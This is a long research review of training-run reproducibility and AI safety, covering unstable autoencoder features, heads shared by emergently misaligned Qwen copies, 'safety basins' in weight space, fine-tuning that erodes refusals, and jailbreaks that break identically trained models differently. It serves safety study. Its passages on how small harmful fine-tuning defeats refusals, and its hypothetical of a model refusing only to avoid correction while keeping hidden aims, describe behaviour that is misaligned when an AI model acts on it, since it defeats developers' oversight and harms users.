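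Rivière and Trott found a similar mixture in nine runs of the 14-million-weight Pythia model. In every run, the strength of the heads' links from "lamb" to its adjective changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of training. The head with the strongest link was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. Because layers work in a fixed order, this is a real difference in how the models are built.

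Bali and colleagues compared far more runs, with up to 50 seeds for each of 26 small GPT-style designs. In one eight-layer design, first-layer heads had almost perfect matches in other runs, but the average similarity in the fifth layer was only about 0.70. Middle layers were generally the least consistent, especially in deeper models. The signal that passes from layer to layer, to which all the heads contribute, seemed more consistent across runs. However, Bali and colleagues used a different measure of similarity for this signal, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable.

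The training method also affected how alike the runs were. Bali and colleagues replaced the Adam training algorithm with AdamW, which shrinks weights towards zero in a different way. The heads of deeper models became much more consistent across seeds, and the models' predictions stayed about as good. Developers who want their findings about one run to apply to the next may therefore be able to make this more likely through their choice of training algorithm.

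### Feature dictionaries that disagree about one network

Many researchers prefer to compare features, which are directions in a network's internal signals that seem to stand for something, such as legal language or a percent sign. They find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of features. It approximates each internal signal h as

h ≈ b + z1·e1 + z2·e2 + …,

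where b is a fixed offset, each e is a feature's direction and each z is its strength. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one signal.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries on the same layer of one Pythia model, with identical data in the same order but different seeds. They paired the features one to one and called a pair shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46°). Only 42% of the features were shared. For larger dictionaries of Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

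Both dictionaries describe the same network, so this disagreement can't come from a difference between networks. Two separately trained language models compared in this way might therefore show a 42% overlap and still have identical mechanisms. The overlap also depended on choices unrelated to the language model. Paulo and Belrose found that it was lower for larger dictionaries, and higher when they trained the dictionaries for longer or used an older type.

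Two good dictionaries can have no features in common under the 0.7 rule. In three dimensions, for example, one might have features along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Each set consists of three perpendicular directions and spans the whole space, but the highest cosine similarity between a feature in one and a feature in the other is 2/3.

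In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another dictionary. Most features came back in nearly every dictionary, while a smaller, unstable group came back in almost none. Removing many of the unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features often responded to superficial things such as word fragments.

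As a group, the unstable features filled a similar part of the space in each dictionary, which suggests that the dictionaries divide the same region differently. But that region was large, with an effective size of about 60% of the layer's dimensions. Two random regions of that size would also overlap a good deal, so the overlap alone is modest evidence.

The disagreement matters for safety because some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. Paulo and Belrose found that many features that appeared in only one dictionary had clear meanings. A developer who finds no feature for deception in one dictionary therefore can't conclude that the model has none.

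### Shared heads in misaligned models

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues demonstrated it with models trained to write insecure code. Later work produced the same effect with bad medical, financial and sports advice, which raises the question of whether different harmful data change the same parts of a model.

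Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion weights. One copy learned from harmful medical advice, one from risky financial advice and one from dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. To find the heads involved, they took these steps for each copy:

1. They ran the copy on 50 pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned, and averaged the difference in its internal signals. This gave a direction associated with misalignment.
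2. They took one head's output from the copy, put it into the original model, and measured how far the original's signals moved in that direction.
3. They repeated this for all 368 heads in the layers before the one where they measured the signals, and kept the five with the largest effect.

Three heads appeared in all three lists, far more than chance would predict. If each list were a random choice of five from 368 heads, we'd expect only about 0.001 heads to appear in all three. All the selected heads came from six neighbouring layers, but even a random choice from the 96 heads in those layers would give only about 0.014. However, the test may have made agreement more likely, because Haseeb and Tahir used the same pairs of answers for every copy, and the medical copy had written all of them.

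As each copy answered questions, they replaced the outputs of its own five selected heads with the original model's. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The table gives the share of answers that another AI model judged to be misaligned but coherent.

| Fine-tuning data | No heads restored | Five selected heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
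| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Restoring the selected heads reduced misaligned answers in every copy without making the answers less coherent. The result is least certain for the medical copy, where the advantage over restoring random heads was 10.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 20.2). Some misaligned answers remained, so other parts of the models contribute too.

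This final test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. These prompts may not be typical, since the copies gave misaligned answers 27–35% of the time on a separate set of 168 prompts, well below the rates in the table's first column. A different set could change the figures considerably.

Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between copies. They measured each copy's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one, and calculated

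(preference with another copy's heads − preference with the original model's heads) / (preference with its own heads − preference with the original model's heads).

A value of 1 means the borrowed heads have the same effect as the copy's own. The financial copy averaged 0.59 with the medical copy's heads, and the other five combinations ranged from 0.83 to 1.19. So the heads are partly interchangeable, at least for preferences between fixed answers.

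All three copies began as the same model, and Haseeb and Tahir used the same random seed for each round of fine-tuning. Their experiment therefore shows that different harmful data can act through the same heads of one model, but leaves open whether a separately pretrained model would become misaligned in the same way.

### Common data and a common starting point

Separate pretraining runs have the same design and usually the same text, so anything that recurs across seeds, such as the appearance of induction heads or the timing of new abilities, probably comes from one or both. Shared data would also help explain why larger models' predictions become more alike late in training. But most of these experiments keep the design fixed, so they can't separate its influence from that of the data. Results from the modular addition networks suggest that design can matter a good deal even when the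 task stays the same.

Runs that start from the same trained model can share much finer details, including the exact positions of heads. The misaligned copies of Qwen inherited the same heads in the same positions, already doing particular jobs, and fine-tuning probably adapted some of them. These details differ between runs that start from different random weights. Even the layer differed between the Pythia runs, and the four runs of the 3-million-weight model used different numbers of heads for the same job.

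A monitor that checks three particular heads for signs of misalignment might therefore work on other fine-tuned versions of the same model. After a new pretraining run, however, developers would have to look for the right heads again, and there might be no equivalent ones. To test this, researchers could fine-tune models pretrained from different seeds on the same harmful advice, trace the heads responsible for misalignment in each, and compare the heads' effects rather than their positions.

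## How far safe behaviour survives changes to the weights

Developers often keep training a chat model after its safety training, for example to teach it a new task. If well-behaved models fill a broad region of weight space, modest changes to the weights should preserve their good behaviour. Researchers have mostly tested this on refusals of harmful requests, because they are easy to count.

### Random changes to a chat model

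Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, developed the standard test:

1. Draw a random number for every weight. Together these numbers give a random direction in weight space.
2. Rescale the direction in each layer so that it is as long as the layer's own list of weights.
3. Move the model by α times this direction. At α = 0.1, every layer moves by a tenth of its own length.
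4. Give the changed model 80 harmful requests and record the share it doesn't refuse, S(α).
5. Repeat for other values of α.

The weights θi of layer i change by α·|θi|·di/|di|, where di is that layer's part of the random direction. Without this rescaling, a change that barely affects a layer with large weights could ruin one with small weights.

Peng and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. Near its original weights, each model refused harmful requests about as reliably as before. Peng and colleagues named this region a safety basin. Beyond it, the refusals disappeared almost all at once.

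The sharp edge may partly result from how answers are scored. A model's probability of refusing can fall smoothly without changing its answer until another answer becomes more likely. Chen, Wei and colleagues found similar basins for maths, programming and general knowledge when they scored each written answer as right or wrong, but a smooth landscape when they scored the probabilities instead (*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, 2025).

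Peng and colleagues detected refusals by searching for standard phrases, so gibberish counted as compliance. Llama 2 did produce gibberish at α = 0.5 and −0.5. But at α = −0.25 it solved a simple sum and then began to answer a request it should have refused. At α = 0.25, in the opposite direction, it still refused but could no longer do the sum. They found a similar basin using a second detector, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text.

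They also followed the straight line from the base version of Llama 2, which had only been pretrained, to the chat version. The chat model complied with harmful requests far less often than the base model, and with the chat model's own prompt format, the compliance rate barely changed near the chat end of the line. That format made the base model look safer than it was, because it sometimes repeated the safety instructions in its prompt and the detector counted this as a refusal.

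Larger models seem to tolerate more change to their weights. The basin was wider in Llama 2 13B than in Llama 2 7B. In the Qwen2.5 family, Chen and colleagues found hardly any basin at 0.5 billion weights, while the basin at 32 billion was nearly twice as wide as at 7 billion. The density of solutions around the pretrained weights also rose with model size in this family.

### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues summarise a safety landscape in one number:

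VISAGE = the average of 100 − S(α), for α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, leaving out points where S(α) = 100.

S is a percentage, and a higher score means that models with nearby weights behave more safely. The score is averaged over three random directions, because using eight changed it little. Llama 3 scored 90.4 with Llama 2's safety instructions, Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Mistral scored 82.0. Vicuna scored 77.4 in one table and 73.3 in another. Before their weights were changed, all four models complied with fewer than 3% of 520 harmful requests, so testing the unchanged models showed little difference between them.

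Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest a separate measure of width. The score isn't a volume. Suppose one model refuses everything up to α = 0.1 in either direction, another does so up to α = 0.4, and both comply with everything beyond those limits. Both models score 100 if we leave out the points where S(α) = 100, but they score 20 and 80 if we include them.

The score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. When Peng and colleagues removed the system prompt from an earlier version of Mistral, its score fell from 74.1 to 20.8, although its weights were the same. Which weights belong to a safety basin therefore depends on the test, just as the aligned segment in the two-weight model depended on the test inputs.

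Small random changes to the weights can make a model safer. Some attack prompts that worked on Llama 2 and Vicuna stopped working on slightly altered copies, presumably because the attackers had tuned the prompts to the original weights. Only four of these prompts worked on the original Llama 2, so the sample for that model is small.

### Why fine-tuning can still weaken refusals

After Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on ten harmful examples, it complied with 90% of the 80 requests. Vicuna, which has a lower VISAGE score, complied with 95%, but two models are too few to show that the score predicts vulnerability. Llama 2 still refused almost all the requests when Peng and colleagues instead fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples and 100 safe ones.

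A model can tolerate large random changes to its weights and still be vulnerable to small changes from training, because a random direction has almost no overlap with any particular direction. If a random direction in n dimensions has length 1, the squares of its coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical coordinate, which measures the overlap with one particular direction, is about 1/√n. With 7 billion weights, that is about 1/84,000. (Peng and colleagues use the average size of the overlap, √(2/(πn)), which is about 1/105,000.) A random change would have to be about 84,000 times as long as a fine-tuning change to go equally far in the fine-tuning direction.

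Chen and colleagues provide distances for the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, measured as straight lines in weight space.

| Change to the weights | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random change, with at least 90% of answers still safe | 251 |
| From the chat model to its base model | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, two settings | 0.25 and 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.071 |

A random change to the weights with a length of 251 moves the model only about 0.003 in any given direction. Harmful fine-tuning produced a change about 3,500 times shorter, but its full length of 0.071 lay in one direction, so it moved the model 24 times as far that way as the random change would. Chen and colleagues found that safety fell quickly along that direction while performance on knowledge, maths and programming held up.

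The usual kinds of fine-tuning are said to stay inside the basin because they move the weights a distance of less than 251. But the base model, which has had no safety training, is also well within that distance, so the basin can't be a ball with a radius of 251.

Safe behaviour can survive random weight changes of length 251 even if it tolerates very little change along any single axis. If the safe weights formed a cube in 7 billion dimensions that extended 0.025 from its centre along each axis, practically every random move of length 251 from the centre would stay inside, because it would change each coordinate by only about 0.003. A move of 0.03 along one axis would leave the cube.

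Chen and colleagues also prove how much tolerance a basin guarantees. If a model gives safe answers at a rate p when every weight receives random noise with standard deviation σ, then after any move of length D the noisy model's rate is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guarantee is 61% after a move of 0.003 but only 2% after a move of 0.01. Every kind of fine-tuning in the table goes further than that. The guarantee covers the worst possible direction, so most moves should do much less damage.

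This leaves the question of why harmless training data would move a model in a dangerous direction. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, approximate the damage from a small change Δ in the weights by

½·Δᵀ·F·Δ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's safe answers react to movement in each direction. Suppose only d directions matter, all with curvature λ. A step of length η straight along one of them does damage η²λ/2, while a random step of the same length does an average of η²λd/(2n). With 100 sensitive directions among 7 billion, the random step does 70 million times less damage.

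Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can start out perpendicular to the sensitive directions and then bend towards them. As a made-up example, let a be an ordinary weight and s a sensitive one, both starting at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss be −a − c·a·s. At the start, the slope points only along a, so the first step does no damage. As training proceeds, a grows roughly like the training time t. This creates a slope along s, which then grows roughly like c·t²/2. The damage, ½λs², is then about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

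Fine-tuning that tries to avoid the sensitive directions can therefore fail if it checks them only at the start. The result holds early in training and only if the bending is strong enough. Springer and colleagues couldn't measure the bending because that took too much computation, but they did confirm that sensitivity concentrates in few directions. In two small models, a score for how far each update moved along those directions mostly separated damaging datasets from harmless ones. The score missed one damaging dataset and didn't work well for LoRA, a method that reduces computation by training small matrices added to the model.

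### A basin that is long in one direction and short in another

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two chosen directions. The alignment direction is the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's weights. The harmful direction is the change in weights produced by fine-tuning on harmful examples. The table gives the furthest relative distance each model could move in each direction while staying safe.

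| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this shape a narrow safety basin and warn that movement perpendicular to the alignment direction quickly destroys safety. This can be true of only some perpendicular directions, because the random directions that Peng and colleagues used were almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction, and the models tolerated them well. Moving too far backwards along the long direction is also unsafe, because it leads to the base model.

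They also report that the harmful direction is unusually close to perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an overlap of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But the random figure is a poor baseline for a comparison across all 7 billion weights, because a random direction should then have an overlap of about 0.00001, hundreds of times smaller.

Yang and colleagues tried to keep Llama 2 safe while fine-tuning it on a news classification task by penalising movement perpendicular to the alignment direction. Across five versions of the data, in which up to 20% of the examples were harmful, the penalty reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.1%. Accuracy on the task stayed at about 83%. Penalising movement along the alignment direction instead didn't help. The perpendicular penalty may work partly by keeping the model close to where it started.

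### How continued training changes the basin

Fine-tuning can also change the basin around the model. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 ordinary instructions and measured VISAGE over 100 random directions. They compared randomly chosen examples with examples that produced medium-sized gradients, which change the weights by a moderate amount.

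| Model | Training examples | VISAGE | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 78.5 | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Medium gradient | 65.5 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medium gradient | 59.3 | 4.9% |

They set the range of α separately for each model, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Because the basin's edge is sharp, they warn that a single large step could take a model out of it. In their results, however, the models still refused most requests after training, but the surrounding region had become less safe. A developer who checked only refusals at the final weights would miss some of this loss of safety.

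Fine-tuning may leave much of a model's safety training in place. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, compared the loss surfaces around one chat model before and after fine-tuning. The pattern of curvature changed by 1.46% for harmful content and by 20.37% for general text. Across six models, losses on individual harmful examples before fine-tuning correlated with those afterward at between 0.77 and 0.995. The researchers infer that fine-tuning moves safe behaviour to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it.

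These measurements concern the loss on harmful text, which can keep the same pattern across answers even when the model stops refusing. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful answer by the same amount, the correlation would be 1, but the model would have become more likely to give all of those answers. The paper's repair experiment is better evidence. Adjusting the fine-tuned weights reduced harmful responses to 3.0% for Llama 3.1 and 1.5% for Qwen2.5, while performance on the new task stayed similar. So there were weights that combined the new skill with reliable refusals, and a targeted adjustment could find them.

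### Whether safety has directions of its own

If a small set of directions in weight space controlled safety and nothing else, developers could block movement along them and fine-tune freely in all the others. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a set in five Llama and Qwen models. They broke the weight difference between each chat model and its base model into directions and ranked them by how much of the difference each accounted for. The top-ranked directions are the natural candidates for a safety subspace.

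One experiment fine-tuned chat models on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, then kept only the part of the update that lay along chosen directions. The table compares the top half of the ranked directions with an equal number of directions from a random matrix. Harmfulness runs from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

| Qwen2.5 model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Top half kept | Random directions kept | Full update |
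|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Maths accuracy | 47% | 55% | 52% | 60% |
| 1.5 billion | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.68 | 2.16 |
| 3 billion | Maths accuracy | 61% | 65% | 64% | 73% |
| 3 billion | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.99 |
| 7 billion | Maths accuracy | 74% | 75% | 75% | 81% |
| 7 billion | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.48 | 1.96 |

In the two smaller models, the top directions accounted for more of the maths improvement than random directions did, and also for more of the increase in harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that training simply has a strong effect along these directions, whatever the model is trained on. The largest model fits this conclusion less well. Its top directions accounted for 45% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 27% for random directions, but for no more of the maths improvement than random ones did. This might reflect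 something specific to safety, although the maths score had little room to improve.

They also compared the main directions of different updates. If Q and R hold perpendicular directions of length 1 from two updates, with k and m directions respectively, the overlap is

(sum of the squared entries of QᵀR) / (the smaller of k and m).

The overlap is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with maths fine-tuning. If safety had its own subspace, harmful fine-tuning should have overlapped most with the original alignment update, since both change safety.

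This result is compatible with the sharp sensitivity that Springer and colleagues found, because refusals can depend heavily on a few directions that maths training also uses. The experiments tested only flat subspaces, so they can't rule out a more complicated separation.

A related attempt to block emergent misalignment by constraining the weights also failed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies directions in a model's internal signals that are linked to misaligned personas. Preventing the weights from changing along those directions left misaligned answers at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. Removing the directions from the signals throughout training reduced misaligned answers to zero, but the model also completely failed to learn its narrow task, so it's hard to say whether the method prevented misalignment or just prevented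 learning.

### Wide basins around the wrong behaviour

A chat model's refusals survive random changes to its weights, so the model clearly sits in a region with real volume rather than at an isolated point. However, the region is very thin in a few directions, and training can move the weights in those directions. The refusals' robustness is therefore reassuring about rounding errors and other random disturbances, but much less so about further training, which doesn't move the weights in random directions.

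Refusing harmful requests is only one part of alignment. An aligned model must also stay honest, respect people's instructions and pursue the intended goals. Each behaviour has its own region of weight space, and aligned models lie where all the regions overlap. That overlap can be no wider than the narrowest region. Chen and colleagues found that safety and general knowledge responded differently when they moved a model's weights. Safety broke down much sooner in the direction of training on insecure code than in the direction of training on secure code, while general knowledge survived equally well in both.

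Bad behaviour can be stable too. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that models trained on narrow harmful data can learn to misbehave only on that task, but the solution in which they misbehave everywhere is "measurably more stable and more efficient". *An Emergent Mirage* found broad misalignment more brittle, and sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few aligned examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but largely because the aligned answers differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again. So the stability of broad misalignment probably depends on the data.

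A more serious objection is that a model with a hidden unintended goal could have just as wide a safety basin as an aligned one. In the two-weight model, flatness couldn't distinguish the intended rule from "output x2". Similarly, one chat model might refuse harmful requests because it shares its developers' aims, and another because refusing helps it avoid correction until it can pursue its own aims. If both models refused the same requests over the same range of random weight changes, they would get the same VISAGE score.

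## Whether safety training gives the same result each time

A wide safety basin protects one trained model's refusals against random changes to its weights, but repeating the same training could still produce a model that refuses different requests. Developers who retrain a model need to know whether this happens, because it affects how much of their earlier safety testing still applies.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether safety training gives the same result each time. It checked whether the same jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals, would work on two models with the same training.

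### 150 models with the same safety training

Chang and colleagues started with DataDecide, a public collection of language models pretrained on 25 data recipes. A recipe is a body of text and the choices about how to filter and mix it. For each recipe, they took three models with 1 billion weights that differed only in their pretraining seed.

They then ran the same post-training twice on each of the 75 models, with different seeds, which produced 150 models. The post-training used 866,138 example conversations, about 13% from safety datasets, and then pairs of better and worse answers. The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

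Each model answered each of 3,212 harmful prompts 20 times, for more than 9 million answers across all models. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. A model's refusal profile is the list of 3,212 numbers giving its share of non-refusals on each prompt. Two profiles correlate strongly if the two models tend to refuse the same prompts.

Twenty answers give only a rough measure of how often a prompt works. If a model gives way half the time, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Even two identical models would therefore have slightly different profiles. Chang and colleagues corrected for this in three steps:

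1. Split a model's 20 answers to each prompt into two sets of ten, and correlate the two resulting profiles. Call this correlation h.
2. Estimate the reliability of the full profile as ρ = 2h/(1 + h).
3. Divide the correlation between models A and B by √(ρA·ρB).

In twelve of the models, the uncorrected correlation averaged 0.930 between models built on the same pretraining run and 0.767 between models from separate runs. Reliability was around 0.945, so the corrected values are about 0.98 and 0.81.

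Chang and colleagues also repeated the post-training of these twelve models with the same seeds, changing only how the work was divided among the processors. The correlation between each model and its repeat averaged 0.945 before the correction and 0.9999 after. So the correction seems to work, and repeating post-training with the same seeds gives almost exactly the same refusals.

### Agreement within and between pretraining runs

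The table compares pairs of models by what they have in common. The middle column, explained below, covers only some of the prompts. In the last column, a prompt "nearly always works" if it gets past a model at least nine times in ten.

| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | Correlation beyond general difficulty | Chance that a prompt that nearly always works on one does so on the other |
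|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.946 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 0.421 | 60.9% |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 | 0.365 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes.

A correlation of 0.811 is still high, partly because some prompts get past almost any model and others get past almost none. To remove this effect, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts that each combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 standard framings. For each model, they estimated how well each framing and each request worked in general, then subtracted both, leaving the model's response to particular combinations. These responses still agreed closely between models from the same pretraining run, but much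 less between models from different runs.

The differences between runs are mostly a matter of degree. Between two runs on the same data, only seven prompts, about 0.2% of the set, nearly always worked on one model and almost never on the other. Chang and colleagues also found that the tenth of prompts that most often got past one model worked about 7% less often on a model from another run on the same data. Separate runs therefore seem to share their main weaknesses and differ in the details.

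That finer pattern is distinctive enough to identify a run. Chang and colleagues used one post-trained model from each run as a reference, then matched each run's other model to the reference with the most similar profile. They found the right run in all 75 cases. With just 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still found it 98% of the time. When they left a run out of the references and tried to identify its data recipe, they succeeded in only 24 of 50 cases.

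The pretraining loss did not predict these differences. Late in training, the losses of the three runs on the main recipe stayed within about 0.01 of their average on held-out text. The same safety training then produced different refusals from base models with nearly equal loss, another example of underspecification.

### Repeating a run from its own seed

In the two-weight model, the starting point determines where training ends, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the result. To check whether this holds for a language model, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the 1-billion-weight models twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order.

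After the same post-training, models from these repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with each other and with the original. For this recipe, the correlation was 0.985 within a single run and 0.814 between runs with different seeds. Repeating the seed therefore produced only about a sixth of the extra agreement that comes from sharing a run.

The probable cause is rounding. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in an order that can vary, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on the order. In a short test, the weights of two runs with the same seed differed by about 2.5 parts in a million after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of full pretraining, the first repeated run was 94% as far from the original in weight space as a run with a different seed. Kwok and colleagues had seen something similar in image classifiers, where changing one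 starting weight was enough to produce a loss barrier.

The models from the repeated runs also behaved differently, so the distance isn't just a matter of reordered neurons.

The seed may have contributed nothing to the agreement. Chang and colleagues trained two more models that shared either the starting weights or the data order with an earlier run. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only the starting weights, 0.822 for pairs that shared only the data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. On harmless prompts, which models sometimes refuse by mistake, runs from the same seed agreed less (0.819) than runs from different seeds (0.851). These figures come from a handful of pretraining runs, so small differences between them mean little.

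The data, code and seed aren't enough to recreate a model whose refusals have passed a safety test, so a developer who wants to keep that model has to save its weights.

### How often the models fail

Two models can fail equally often on different prompts, so Chang and colleagues studied the overall failure rate separately. The pretraining data mattered much more for this rate than for the pattern of failures. Across all 150 models, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in the rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%.

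These shares are uncertain. With only 25 recipes, the 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. When Chang and colleagues used a different model as the judge, the shares became 23%, 49% and 28%, and the pretraining run ranked above the data. All three factors seem to matter, but their order depends on which model is the judge.

The main judge also counted too many answers as failures. It labelled 52.8% of answers as non-refusals, but after comparing a sample with human labels, Chang and colleagues estimated the real figure at about 27.8%.

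Such errors could make models from one run look more alike than they are, because these models often give nearly identical answers and the judge may make the same mistake on each. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one. The correlation was 0.156 higher within a run than between runs by their labels, and 0.203 higher by the judge's. Neither figure includes the correction for noise. The 95% interval for the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect appears to be real, but its size is uncertain.

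### How many runs a safety test needs

A developer might compare the safety of two data recipes by training one model on each. Chang and colleagues made every such comparison in their collection and checked it against the averages of all six models per recipe. The single models ranked the recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The real error rate may be slightly higher, because each six-model average includes the single model being tested.

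The reason is that one model's failure rate can be well above or below the average for its recipe. With B pretraining runs and P post-training seeds for each, the standard error of the estimated average is

√(σB²/B + σP²/(B·P)).

Here σB is the standard deviation between pretraining runs, about 2.7 percentage points, and σP is the standard deviation between post-training seeds, about 2.1 points.

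| Pretraining runs | Post-training seeds per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 points |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 points |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 points |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 points |
| 12 | 1 | about 1 point |

Repeating only the post-training cannot bring the standard error below 2.7 points, because every model starts from the same pretraining run. Two pretraining runs with one post-training seed each give a lower standard error than one pretraining run with four post-training seeds.

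If two recipes really differ by 5 points and the errors follow a normal distribution, a test with one model per recipe ranks them in the wrong order about 15% of the time, because the measured difference has a standard error of 3.44 × √2, or about 4.9 points. With three pretraining runs per recipe, the chance of a wrong ranking falls to about 4%.

The better test takes much more computing time. One of the repeated pretraining runs took about 745 processor-hours, while post-training one model took about 30. Chang and colleagues report that each of the ten 7-billion-weight models in Madaan's study took about 15,000 hours on an older processor.

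Some safety tests try to find a model's worst weakness rather than its average failure rate. The worst weakness is even harder to generalise from one model to another. The most effective of the 91 framings on one model was also the most effective on the other in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. A developer who fixes a model's worst weakness may therefore find that a different weakness is the worst after retraining.

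Testing several runs can also show which weaknesses they share. On average, 16.2% of prompts nearly always worked on both models from one pretraining run. Only 6.8% nearly always worked on all six models from one recipe, and 0.5% on one model from each of the 75 runs. The prompts that work across all the runs probably reveal something about the training method, while the rest partly reflect chance.

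A developer who only needs to know whether one finished model is safe to release can test that model instead of repeating its training, though the tests may miss problems. Developers can also test a large model before its training is complete. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family for which Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment during training, and that the assessment found several problems. This kind of check can catch a run that is going wrong, but it can't show how often other runs would go wrong in the same way.

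### Changing the safety data

All these comparisons use the same safety training. Chang and colleagues also replaced the safety examples with the same number from other public sources and post-trained three of the base models again. Among the resulting models, those from the same run still agreed more than those from separate runs, by 0.178, which is about the same difference as before.

Chang and colleagues had predicted that the refusal profiles of models from one pretraining run would keep a correlation above 0.811 after a switch from the old safety set to the new one. The correlation was only 0.558. For models that shared neither the run nor the safety data, it was 0.470. So the pretraining run still had some effect on the refusal profile, but the choice of safety examples had a larger one.

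Nearly all of the drop came from one source of test prompts. The original safety data included examples from that source, and the replacement data didn't. On those prompts, models from one run had a correlation of 0.390 across the two kinds of safety training, compared with 0.821 on the other prompts. The original models had probably learned particular habits from similar examples.

The new safety data also made the models fail less often, which Chang and colleagues hadn't expected. On the main recipe, the failure rate measured by the judge fell from 49% to 25%. The real drop was probably smaller, because the judge's failure labels seemed to be correct more often for the new models.

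Training several times and keeping the best result would probably help much less than the new safety data did. If failure rates follow a normal distribution, the best of three pretraining runs will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations better than the mean. With a standard deviation of 2.7 points, that is a gain of 2.3 points on the judge's scale, about a tenth of the improvement from the new safety data.

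### Whether the result carries over to larger models

Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, but the trend with size depended on which answers they counted. When they counted all non-refusals, the gap between within-run and between-run correlations was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion, which might suggest that runs agree more as models grow. The gap instead grew with size, from 0.064 to 0.114 to 0.165, when they counted only harmful answers. Because these trends conflict and come from only three small models, they are not enough to predict what would happen in today's largest models.

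The twelve 1-billion-weight models trained with the main recipe refused only 70–78% of plainly worded harmful requests. A model that refuses 99.9% of them has less room to vary in its overall refusal rate, although its few failures could still differ between runs.

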